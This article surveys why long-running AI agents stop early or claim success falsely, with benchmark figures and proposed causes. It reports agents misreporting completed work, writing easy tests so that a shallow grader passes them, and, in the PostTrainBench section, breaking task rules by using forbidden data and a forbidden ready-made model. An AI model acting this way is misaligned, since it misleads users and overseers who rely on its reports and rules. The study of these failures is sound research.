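# Premature Declaration of Success and Early Quitting by Long-Running AI Agents

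## How an agent's run ends, and when an ending is too early

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor, until the model or the program around it ends the run. Developers now give agents hours or days for a single task, but the agents often stop long before the time is up. Some hand in a half-built program and report it as finished. Others train one passable model, write a summary and leave most of the computing time unused. Early quitting means that an agent chooses to end a run when further work within the budget would be worth more than the resources it would use. The budget is the clock time, tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), tool calls, computing hours or money that the run may use.

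Early quitting happens while a trained model is working on a task. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to "early stopping", an older machine learning term for when an engineer halts a model's training once its error on held-out data stops falling. This deliberate step usually helps, because more training would only fit the model to quirks of the training set.

### The loop and its exits

The harness, or scaffold, is the program around the model. It supplies the model's tools, manages what goes into the context window (the text the model can take into account at once) and determines when the run ends.

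Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the company's agent software, describes the cycle an agent runs through. The harness sends the model the task, a list of tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, a request to use one or more tools, or both. If the reply contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, which replies again. This repeats until the model sends a reply with no tool request, which becomes the final answer. Anthropic's example is a request to fix the failing tests for one file of a program. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the file and its tests, edits the code and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the model reports this in a text-only reply. The run ends because that reply contains no tool request, and no step in the loop compares the finished work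 with the original request.

A model can therefore end a run of this kind by accident. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent*, a guide to the standard agent in the institute's testing software, models sometimes write that they are about to call a tool and then fail to call it. To guard against this, the institute's agent has a submit tool, and by default the model can declare that it is done only by calling that tool. If a reply contains no tool call, the harness sends a continuation prompt, an automatic message telling the model to carry on, or to call submit if it believes the task is complete. If an operator switches off the submit tool, the run ends at the first reply without a tool call.

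A run can also end when it reaches a limit. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) had agents work through simulated cases of helping a patient obtain care. The agent has 150 actions and a finish tool, and its instructions show how many actions remain. The task text in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) sets a time budget and a budget for calls to a language model, and gives the agent a command for checking each. The run ends when either budget runs out, or sooner if the agent marks the task complete. A full context window can also end a run, and does so by default in the institute's agent, whatever state the work is in. Anthropic's software sets no cap on turns or spending unless the developer adds one.

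Some harnesses give the model almost no opportunity to end a run. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) gave agents up to 24 hours for each of 75 past data science competitions from the site Kaggle, and tested GPT-4o in three harnesses. In two of them, MLAB and OpenHands, runs tended to end early, sometimes within the first few minutes, even though the instructions were to keep improving the score for the full 24 hours. The third, AIDE, repeatedly prompted the model for improvements until the 24 hours were over or the model had produced 500 candidate solutions. The length of a run therefore depends on both the model and the harness, so a short run doesn't by itself reveal a trait of the model.

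### Several behaviours under one name

Leaving budget unused matters most on open-ended tasks, which graders score on a continuous measure or by expert judgment, with no pass mark to show that the work is done. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) sets engineering problems of this kind, and much machine learning research is similar. A request for the most accurate model that a day of computing can produce does not specify when the job is finished. The agent can always try another design or tune another setting, and a single trial may take hours. During the run, it cannot measure the result that counts, which is accuracy on data it has never seen. In MLE-bench, agents could ask a server whether a submission was valid, but the server gave no score. The agent therefore has to decide when to stop by estimating what more work would bring. More time did help GPT-4o modestly on MLE-bench,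 where it earned a medal in 8.7% of the competitions with 24 hours for each and in 11.8% with 100 hours.

False completion, unlike early quitting, means reporting a task as finished when required parts are missing or failing. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, when the database has no record of either. Advani distinguishes this from honest failure, where the agent admits that it could not do the job or passes it to a person. False completion and early quitting often occur together, but an agent can also stop early and accurately list what is still missing, or work until its time runs out and then report a broken program as complete.

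First-pass stopping means ending a run as soon as one result passes the available checks, though the task asks for more. Whether a run stopped too early in this sense depends on the request. The user in Anthropic's example asked for passing tests and got them, so stopping there was right. If the user had also asked for code that handles malformed input, passing the same three tests would have been little evidence that it did. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a particularly simple case of first-pass stopping that was also a false completion. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item to a shop, and the testers had rigged the network to send back a forged success message. The agent declared the job finished at its fifth step, without checking the order's status.

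An agent may also pause to report or to ask a question when nobody is there to answer. This is often the right thing to do in a conversation, but in an overnight run it can leave the agent idle until morning. *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes runs that wait until the user answers or skips the question.

Older models did something similar even when they could not end the run themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity puzzles by nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. An attempt ended only when the model found the correct answer, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. Several models gave up anyway. They summarised their progress, declared the puzzle impossible, asked an absent user for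 help or said goodbye, and made few or no further tool calls despite repeated prompts to continue. On ten unsolved puzzles, between 20% and 60% of the messages from three of the models said that the task could not be done as given, asked for more information or handed instructions to the user. The newest model from each of the two developers hardly did this. If the harness had ended each run at the first reply without a tool call, these messages would have produced very short runs.

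### The standard for "too early"

By the ordinary economic standard, an agent should keep working until the expected gain from more work no longer justifies the resources it would use. Because the standard depends on expected gain, a decision to stop can be sensible even if the agent misses a breakthrough that nobody had reason to foresee.

An invented example puts numbers on the rule. Suppose an agent has eight hours to improve a model, and that its score after *t* hours is

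S(t) = 60(1 − e^(−t/4))

which rises fast at first and then flattens out towards 60. Suppose also that each hour, counting the computing bill and the delay to whoever is waiting, costs the equivalent of 3 points. After *t* hours the score is rising at 15e^(−t/4) points an hour. Setting that rate equal to 3 gives e^(−t/4) = 1/5, so t = 4 ln 5, or about 6.4 hours.

| Stop after | Score | Cost so far | Score minus cost | Gain rate at that moment |
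| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 23.6 | 6.0 | 17.6 | 9.1 points an hour |
| 4 hours | 37.9 | 12.0 | 25.9 | 5.5 points an hour |
| 6.4 hours | 48.0 | 19.3 | 28.7 | 3.0 points an hour |
| 8 hours | 51.9 | 24.0 | 27.9 | 2.0 points an hour |

An agent that stops at two hours scores 23.6 points, against 51.9 at the full limit. The last hour and a half costs more than it adds, so the best stopping point comes before the limit. At two hours, though, another hour would still add more than twice what it costs. On this curve and at this price, stopping at two hours leaves the user 11 points worse off than the best stop, after costs, while continuing to the eighth hour loses less than one point.

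The right stopping time depends on how many points are deducted for each hour of work. At 10 points an hour, it is about 1.6 hours, so the agent that worked for two hours stopped slightly too late. If no points are deducted, the agent should work until it reaches the limit. This is nearly the case for a user who has already paid for the machine and needs nothing before morning. An agent can't apply the rule well without some idea of what its user's time and money are worth, and task instructions often leave that out.

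Real progress is also less smooth than in the formula. Scores can stay flat for hours and then jump when an idea works, so a rule based only on the next hour's expected gain would end the run at every plateau. The agent should instead compare stopping with the best available plan for the remaining budget. For example, a four-hour experiment with a one-in-three chance of adding 45 points gains 15 points on average. That exceeds the 12 points lost by running it, so the agent should run it even if the first three hours add nothing.

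By the same rule, an agent can also stop too late. *BAGEN* (2026) had models predict, at points along a run, whether they could still solve the task within budget. In runs that went on to fail, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. An agent that recognised sooner that the task was hopeless would be right to stop with budget unused.

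### What studies measure, and what the measures miss

The direct way to test whether an agent stopped too early is to make it continue and see whether the result improves enough to justify the extra work. Many studies instead use measures that can be counted from the record of a run.

The simplest measure is the share of the limit used, which is the time or actions spent divided by what the agent was allowed. Cole and colleagues print it beside each model's score. In the invented example, the quitter uses 25% of the limit and the ideal agent uses 80%, so using less than the full limit is not necessarily a fault. A low share may mean that the agent is efficient. In BABA-Bench, Claude Opus 5 averaged 70.7 steps per case and reached every required outcome in 81.6% of its runs, while Inkling averaged 126.7 steps and did so in 7.8%. The share also depends on the limit the evaluator chose. If the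 limit is doubled, an agent that does the same work will have used half the share.

Unused allowance is the amount of a budget left when a run ends, measured in hours, tokens or money. It is the more informative figure when a run has several budgets, because an agent can exhaust one and barely touch another. The two research agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) both spent less than half of their money for model calls, and one finished seven hours before its deadline. Seven hours is nearly all of an eight-hour run but a small part of a week-long one, so the absolute figure should be reported with its share of the total. Neither figure shows whether the agent could have used what was left, since spare money is of little use once the hours have run out.

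On tasks with a pass mark, researchers can report the share of failed runs that the agent ended itself. Vasudevan and colleagues counted 1,053 runs that missed at least one required outcome. The agent ended 744 of them (71%), and 219 reached the action limit. The limit therefore didn't cut most of the failed runs short, but these counts don't show that the agent would have succeeded if it had continued. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a verified route through each case, the share of runs it completed without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5%, and they concluded that the main difficulty was finding the route. An agent with no idea what to try next may lose little by stopping. The share of failed runs ended by the agent also depends on the action limit, since few runs reach a generous one, and it is meaningless for open-ended tasks, where no run officially fails.

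The rate of false completion causes the most confusion, because researchers divide by different totals. Advani found 616 false reports of success in a set of customer-service runs, which is 36% of the 1,730 failed runs but only 6% of all 9,876 runs. Vasudevan and colleagues divide by claims, and found that 233 (32%) of the 717 final summaries that clearly declared a case complete were wrong. The browser study divides by the runs that an agent closed with its completion action. For four agents, between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed, on tasks that the testers had deliberately made harder. These percentages therefore should not be used to rank the agents against each other.

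All of these rates also depend on the agent making a claim that someone can classify. In a second set of runs, on everyday tasks in apps such as email and shopping, Advani had to drop two agent designs that recorded "success" at the end of every run they completed, whatever the outcome. The count also leaves out another 3,120 runs because the agent stopped partway without reporting any status. In BABA-Bench, 34% of the final summaries mixed finished and unfinished work, and Vasudevan and colleagues left them out of the calculation. Reviewers also disagreed about how to classify the summaries. The first two to label them had an agreement score of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

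## Three proposed causes and what each predicts

Counts of unused hours and false claims of success show that agents stop early, but not why. There are three proposed causes, and each calls for a different remedy. Post-training may have taught the agent that short runs are rewarded. The agent may misjudge its work and believe it has finished. Or it may lack goal persistence and stop even though it knows it hasn't met the goal.

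### How each cause would work

The training explanation starts with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, or episode, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring episodes more common. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that an episode ends when the model emits an end marker. Training therefore also teaches the model how long to work. Because long episodes waste computation and accumulate errors, several training methods penalise length.

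Penalizing every attempt for its length can teach an agent to quit early. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a hard task in 100 turns, success earns 1 point and each turn subtracts 0.002. Working to the end scores 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 on average, while giving up after two turns scores −0.004, so training would favour giving up. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, avoids this by penalizing length only in successful attempts. A solution that takes *n* tokens scores 1 if *n* is within an allowance *N*, and 1 − α ln(*n*/*N*) beyond it, where α sets the strength of the penalty.

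A hard cap on run length can also favour short runs. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ended each coding attempt at 100 turns or 131,072 tokens and gave zero reward to any attempt that hit either limit before finishing, so training never rewarded work beyond the hundredth turn.

A penalty on long reasoning can shorten it more than the designers intended. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), which concerns single replies and not agent runs, penalized only reasoning longer than 8,000 tokens. Yet average reasoning length fell from 10,481 tokens without the penalty to 4,012 with it, and the test score fell from 24.6 to 20.9.

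If weak self-assessment is the cause, the agent applies a sensible stopping rule to wrong estimates. It mistakes a half-working program for a finished one, so it sees no value in working longer. Overconfidence shortens a run only if it concerns completed work. Overconfidence about the remaining work can instead keep an agent at a hopeless task, as the late recognition of failure in *BAGEN* suggests.

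An agent without goal persistence could list the missing parts correctly, know that it has time to build them, and end the run anyway. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies persistence on tasks with a target count, such as finding 50 matching items in a code repository. It records a false completion if the agent claims to be finished below the target, and premature stopping if the agent stops below the target without that claim or turns to the user with a question. Missing persistence should mostly produce premature stopping, and weak self-assessment should mostly produce false completions.

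### One decision, worked through each cause

A hypothetical agent has a result with a 0.70 chance of being right, and another hour of work would raise that chance to 0.85. If a right result is worth 1, the hour adds 0.15 in expected value. If the true loss from spending and delay is 0.05, the agent should continue, because the net gain is 0.10.

| Agent | Gain it expects | Cost it acts on | Difference | What it does |
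| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound judgement | 0.15 | 0.05 | +0.10 | Continues |
| Learned length penalty | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | Stops |
| False belief about its work | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 | Stops |
| No persistence | 0.15 | 0.05 | +0.10 | Stops anyway |

The penalised agent has accurate estimates but acts as though the hour carried a penalty of 0.20. The overconfident agent uses the right penalty but believes that its chance of success is already 0.95 and would rise only to 0.97. The agent without persistence has every number right but doesn't act on them. All three runs end at the same moment with the same work done, so you can't tell them apart from a record of the time used.

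### Tests that would separate the causes

Each proposed cause predicts a different response to new information. An experimenter could test this by giving agents a bare prompt to continue, the accurate odds, or a trustworthy outside verdict that the work is not done.

A verdict that the work is wrong should raise the gain an agent expects from continuing. If the work is right 70% of the time now and 85% after another hour, the hour repairs half of the cases that are currently wrong (0.15 out of 0.30). The verdict therefore raises the expected gain from 0.15 to 0.50. This outweighs even a learned penalty of 0.20, so the agent should resume. The overconfident agent expected to repair 0.02 out of 0.05, or 40% of the wrong cases, so it should resume too.

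| What the agent receives | Learned length penalty | False belief | No persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Continue", with no other information | Stops again (−0.05) | Stops again (−0.03) | Resumes, perhaps briefly |
| Accurate odds: 0.70 now, 0.85 after an hour | Stops (−0.05) | Continues (+0.10) | Stops |
| Trusted verdict: "not done" | Continues (+0.30) | Continues (+0.35) | Stops |

If a "not done" verdict gets an agent working again, that doesn't prove false confidence caused the stop. Accurate odds are a better test, because they should change the overconfident agent's behaviour but not the penalised agent's. The experimenter should also supply the odds or the verdict during the run, since any message sent after the agent stops is itself a prompt to resume.

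These predictions assume, for simplicity, that another hour of work never spoils a working result. But *Termination Lag* (2026), a study of coding agents that keep going after solving a problem, cites work by Kim and colleagues in which later edits destroyed a correct fix. The predictions also assume that the agent weighs the learned penalty against the gain. Training might instead leave the agent with a habit of stopping after a certain number of turns, and a verdict might have no effect on that habit.

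A bare "continue" also usually gives the agent information, since it may reasonably infer that someone is dissatisfied. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found that prompting web agents to interact for longer, with no extra training, raised their success rate. The agents had evidently been leaving useful work undone, but the prompt could have helped by correcting a mistaken belief or by restoring their persistence, and the result fits both explanations equally well.

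An intervention that keeps an agent working may still not help it finish the task. Cai and colleagues tested a harness that did not let a run end until a checker had confirmed the target count. Agents in this harness kept working but completed none of a set of small data-checking and file-repair tasks, the same result as agents that were free to stop. When the harness also tracked which items were pending and which had passed, agents completed between 25% and 50% of the tasks.

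A developer could also test the training explanation by training copies of one model on the same tasks with different caps or length penalties, then giving every copy the same long task. If training is the cause, the copies trained on shorter episodes should stop sooner. *Thinking vs. Doing* shows that researchers can adjust the length of attempts as training proceeds. Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence, because developers change many other things at once. In one such comparison, Cole and colleagues found that two Claude models used a fairly steady share of their time limit, across limits that differed by a factor of up to 128. A habit of stopping after a set number of turns would not produce that pattern, but a learned tendency to pace work to a deadline could.

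Self-ratings can also test whether false confidence causes early stops. If it does, then among runs of equal true quality, the agent should stop sooner in those it rates higher. High ratings alone are weak evidence, because an overconfident agent can still work almost to the time limit. Cole and colleagues tested fourteen models, and all of them overestimated their scores on hidden tests, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which used 95% of their time on average.

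Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, show how to measure judgement, belief and action separately. They gave agents a search tool that sometimes failed without warning and a limit of eight actions per question. At each step, they copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the latest result was useful, and how likely the agent was to succeed if it continued, and if it answered now. The agent never saw these questions, so they couldn't affect its run.

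The models rated a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, yet most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven models answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions when forced to answer at that point, but it answered only one of the 284 when it was free to keep searching. Llama-3.1-8B stopped to answer at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

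These agents failed by stopping too late, and most of the detailed results come from small models on short tasks, so the results don't explain why a stronger agent abandons a day-long project. They do show that an agent can act without regard to its stated beliefs. The missing-persistence explanation depends on this kind of mismatch between beliefs and actions, which also means that correcting an agent's beliefs may not correct when it stops.

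### Why one observation rarely settles the matter

The three causes can overlap, because training may have produced the false confidence or low persistence that an agent shows when it stops. In BAGEN, the training method changed what a small model reported about its own chances of success. Fine-tuning on worked examples raised its accuracy at predicting whether a task was still feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. With reinforcement learning but without those examples, training collapsed, and in some cases the model declared every task impossible.

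A model can also learn poor stopping from another model, without any length penalty. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) describes this problem in training a small research agent on the work of larger "teacher" models, which often stopped at arbitrary points or went on indefinitely. The developers made the teacher keep expanding each report past its natural end, then chose the highest-scoring draft as the stopping point. A model that simply copied its teacher would have learned to stop arbitrarily, which might look like low persistence to an observer.

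The causes are especially hard to separate in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, by Yuqian Fu, who trains and evaluates coding agents. Fu describes agents that reason about which tests an evaluator will probably run, write a couple of easy ones, and end the run once these pass. Fu attributes this to a learned tendency to cater to an imagined grader. Such an agent may be right that its work will pass a shallow check, so it need not be overconfident. It may also work persistently toward that lower standard. Fu reports that a forced loop and better training examples both help a good deal, but this is one practitioner's experience without published measurements, and more than one cause could explain why both remedies work.

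### Measuring goal-directedness apart from ability

To test for missing persistence, researchers have to rule out the possibility that the agent simply couldn't do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure compares a model's actual result with the best result its own abilities would allow:

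goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model used its full ability, and 0 means that it did no better than random choices. If random choices would build a 15 cm tower, the model's full ability would build a 17 cm tower, and the model builds a 16 cm tower, its score is 0.5. A weak model can score 1 if it uses all the ability it has.

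In one task from Everitt and colleagues, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contains random error, so repeated measurements give a better estimate. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could measure blocks when that was its only job. They then simulated which blocks a model with that accuracy would choose, and used the height of the resulting tower as the ceiling. Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build the towers despite random disturbances.

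Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the longer context didn't explain the decline. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. This closely resembles the invented example's agent without persistence, which identifies what would improve the result but doesn't do it.

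The models kept roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though they stayed far below its ceiling. The measure depends on models showing their full ability on the small subtasks. The tasks were also short, usually no more than about a hundred steps, with at most five blocks. Everitt and colleagues add that developers may have fine-tuned models to keep outputs short or finish promptly, and that such training could compete with the goal in the prompt. A low score could therefore result from training.

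Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this measure on newer models, but Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied related behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate grid mazes. Its choices got worse as the mazes grew larger and denser, but stayed about the same when a maze was rotated or mirrored. It was also sometimes distracted by a key that opened nothing, which it picked up in 17% of runs in mazes that had one. The researchers could partly reconstruct the model's position, goal and next moves from its internal activity. They did not measure whether it would give up, and they warn that repeated failure may reflect limited ability.

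*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared models with people on a task in which players can switch goals. People tend to stay with a goal long after a better one is available. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar bias, while in other models the bias ranged from one extreme to the other. Models of the same generation may therefore differ widely in persistence, and greater persistence is not always better.

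### Rival explanations

An agent may judge its present work correctly but misjudge how much another hour would improve it. In the invented example, suppose the agent knows that its chance of success is 0.70 but expects another hour to raise it only to 0.73. It stops because the expected gain of 0.03 is less than the 0.05 needed to justify the hour. This is a failure of self-assessment, since the term covers estimates of time, but the agent would not rate its work highly. Telling it how long experiments take should change its decision, but giving it a more accurate score for its present work would not.

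The agent may also stop, reasonably, because it doesn't know how to proceed. Giving it a hint about the next step would test this, and the benefit of verified routes in BABA-Bench suggests that this cause explains many failed runs there. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses planted obstacles to separate justified stops from premature ones. For example, an agent should report a read-only file system that prevents it from saving its fix, but retry a version-control command that fails once.

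An agent might stop with hours to spare because it is worried about its context window filling up. If so, when it stops should depend more on how much text it has accumulated than on how much time has passed, and a larger window should delay the stop.

Finally, a harness may end a run when the model has only stopped to report progress. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max was assigned a research project. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had proposed a hypothesis but written no experiment code. It reported that the first stage was complete and ended with "Ready for your next instruction." The harness treated this message as the end of the run, which scored zero. The paper classifies the case as premature termination by an agent that gave up, but one prompt to continue could have shown whether the model would keep working.

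## How much of their time agents use on machine learning research benchmarks

Several benchmarks give agents a fixed number of hours for machine learning research and record how many they use. Most of this evidence comes from researchers letting the agents run and noting when they stopped. It is harder to find out whether the agents would have improved their results by using the remaining hours.

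### Early runs on MLE-bench

On MLE-bench (Chan et al., October 2024), GPT-4o earned fewer medals in the two harnesses where it tended to stop early. It won a medal in 0.8% of competitions with MLAB and 4.4% with OpenHands, compared with 8.7% with AIDE, which kept prompting the model for improvements. AIDE's longer runs may have helped, but its design may have helped too, because its developers built it for Kaggle competitions, while MLAB and OpenHands are general-purpose.

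Some runs in all three harnesses ended early by accident, when the agents started commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk and the system killed the process. The agents also rarely mentioned how long their code would take, which makes it hard to plan a day of computing.

How an agent spends extra time also matters. One attempt of 100 hours earned GPT-4o a medal in 11.8% of competitions, while six separate attempts of up to 24 hours each produced at least one medal in 17.0%. The second figure overstates what a user would get, because it counts a competition if any of the six attempts earned a medal, and a user who can't see the scores would have to guess which attempt to submit.

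### Ten hours on PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, to post-train a small language model. It used four base models and seven target tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and health advice, for a total of 28 combinations. Each agent had to find its own training data and write its own training code. The overall score is a weighted average across the seven tests. The base models score 7.5 without post-training, and the versions post-trained by their developers score 51.1.

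The agents could check the time left with one command and use an evaluation script to score their model on the target test during the run. The prompt asked for maximum performance, allowed several rounds of work and forbade asking the user for feedback. But it described the ten hours as a maximum and, unlike the MLE-bench instructions, didn't tell the agents to use all of them.

Most agents stopped well before the limit. The table shows run times that Rank and colleagues report for four models. The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

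| Agent | Time used | Share of ten hours | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, medium effort | 53 minutes | 9% | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, high effort | 1 hour 39 minutes | 17% | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Typically 2–3 hours | 20–30% | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Typically 2–3 hours | 20–30% | 17.2 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, low effort | 3 hours 45 minutes | 37% | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, medium effort | 4 hours 3 minutes | 41% | 19.7 |
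| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, high effort | 5 hours 29 minutes | 55% | 17.2 |

GPT-5.2, which had the third-highest score at 21.4, also left part of its time unused. Many Qwen3 Max runs ended after 30 minutes to three hours without producing a valid model. Rank and colleagues also tried 20-hour runs but dropped them because agents often stopped well before the tenth hour.

A run can also be short because the agent misunderstands the harness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run jobs in the background, and the agent may wrongly assume that they will finish after its last message. In this benchmark they don't, so a half-finished training job would be lost. The researchers therefore told Claude agents to let every process finish before sending their last message.

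One run that Rank and colleagues describe in detail lasted 9 hours and 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 was training Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to write short Python functions. It began a training job on 203,178 examples, and after nearly six hours the job was 38% complete with another nine hours to go. The job then timed out. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and got a model that solved 28.7% of the test problems. In the last hour, the agent trained again on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%.

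This run used 93% of its budget, but more than half of that time produced nothing usable. The agent had committed to almost 15 hours of training within a ten-hour limit, which is the opposite mistake from quitting early. If it had quit after the failed job, it would have had no trained model, and if it had stopped at its first working model, it would have missed a further 8.6-point improvement.

The models in the table date from late 2025 and early 2026. Newer models still vary widely in how much of their time they use, with averages on OWE-Bench ranging from 8% to 95% of the time limit.

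The version of *PostTrainBench* presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, gives the best agent a score of 27.9, up from 23.2 in March. In April 2026, the benchmark's leaderboard added entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 labeled "Reprompted", which means that a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. Both models also have entries without reprompting. Comparing one model's two entries is a better way to measure how much using the leftover hours improves the score than comparing two different models, because the model's ability stays the same.

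### Do longer runs cause higher scores?

Rank and colleagues found that, within each harness, agents with longer runs tended to score higher, and they suggest that getting agents to use their full time could improve results. Task difficulty can't explain the link, because every agent faced the same 28 combinations of model and test, but differences in ability could. A stronger agent may have more ideas worth trying, and so run longer and score higher even if the later hours add little.

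In the table, the time a model used is a poor guide to how well it did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex both typically stopped after two to three hours, but Sonnet scored 9.9 and GPT-5.2 Codex scored 17.2. GPT-5.3 Codex at high effort scored 17.8 in well under two hours. The Claude and GPT models ran in different harnesses, which may explain part of the gap between them.

Comparing the same model at different effort settings removes differences in ability, and the results are mixed. High effort nearly doubled GPT-5.3 Codex's run time and raised its score by 4 points. It also used 2.8 times as many tokens, so the gain may have come from more reasoning rather than more time. For GPT-5.1 Codex Max, high effort added almost an hour and a half compared with medium effort, but the score was 2.5 points lower. Rank and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning filled the context window, so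 the harness had to summarise earlier work more often. The drop is no larger than the normal variation between runs, so it may be chance.

Changing the time limit gives better evidence that time matters. Agents scored about 10 to 12 with one hour, while Opus 4.5 scored 17.1 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 with ten hours. But Opus 4.5's score levelled off at around five hours, so a run that stopped then, with half its time unused, may have lost very little.

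GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving as the time limit was raised toward ten hours, even though it used only about four hours on average. Some runs were much longer than average, and these may account for the gain. A longer limit may also change what an agent attempts from the start, since a three-hour training job makes sense with a ten-hour limit but not with a four-hour one. If so, a longer limit can help even agents that stop well before reaching it.

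Working longer can also lead agents to break rules. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after about two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. After hours of failed training, with about three hours left, it used them to generate data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context window. After repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model that the rules forbade it to use. In both cases, the agent would have done better to stop and report that its training had failed.

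### Filling spare hours with fresh attempts

If an agent finishes early, the simplest use of the remaining time is to start again. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured the effect of restarting on 29 of the MLE-bench competitions, with one A100 processor per run. It tested GLM 5.2 and a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with different time limits for a single attempt. Even with a limit of 12 hours, the agents used far less than that on average.

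This is weak evidence of early quitting, because the instructions encouraged short runs. The agent had to test its design using little compute, then do exactly one full training run. Once that run succeeded, it was allowed no more heavy training, so an agent that finished a good run in two hours and stopped was following its instructions.

The researchers then filled the budget with independent attempts and kept the one with the best validation score, a method called best-of-N. The validation score is the agent's own estimate of accuracy from data it has set aside. The researchers ran many attempts and combined the results afterwards, adding attempts until the next one would have exceeded the total time allowed. Because most attempts were short, several could fit into a six-hour budget even when each had a limit of 12 hours.

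The results for GLM 5.2 are below. A percentile of 60 means the agent beat 60% of the human entries in the original competition.

| How the time was used | Percentile of the submission chosen | Percentile of the best submission made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt, limit of 6 hours | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| Fresh attempts for 12 hours | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| Fresh attempts for 24 hours | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| One continued session of 24 hours | 69.3 | 71.2 |

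Making fresh attempts for 12 hours raised the result by 7.4 points over a single attempt. Another 12 hours added 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. A single attempt kept improving as its time limit rose, but when the total budget was six hours, best-of-N gained little from raising the limit on each attempt above three hours.

Choosing between fresh attempts loses part of their value. After 24 hours, the best submission was almost 7 points better than the one chosen. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest this happens because each attempt sets aside different data for validation, which makes the scores hard to compare. An agent working in one session can use the same validation data throughout, and the gap in that case was only 1.9 points.

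In the continued session, each time the agent stopped, the harness replied with a short message giving the time left. The agent could train and submit as many models as it liked. It won medals in 59.4% of the competitions, 11.9 percentage points more than best-of-N. The session also lifted the rule against further training and gave the agent extra tools for checking the time and running background jobs, so the gain can't be attributed only to the prompts to continue.

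Kimi K3 and the final version of DeepSeek V4 Pro also did better in one long session. The much smaller Gemma 4 31B won more medals in one long session, but its average percentile was 4.0 points lower than with fresh attempts. Its smaller context window may have been a handicap over 24 hours, or it may be worse at directing its own work. Continuing the same session therefore isn't always the best use of a spare budget.

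Brilliantov and colleagues also found that time limits affect an agent's work long before they run out. They gave the DeepSeek preview prompts that differed only in the time allowed. Its results after the same number of hours varied considerably with the total time allowed, which suggests that it was planning around the limit. This makes it more plausible that GPT-5.1 Codex Max gained from being allowed hours it didn't use. More reminders don't necessarily help, though. When the harness sent reminders to GLM 5.2 after 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of its time, the average percentile fell by 5.5 points, perhaps because the messages were distracting.

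### What another hour is worth

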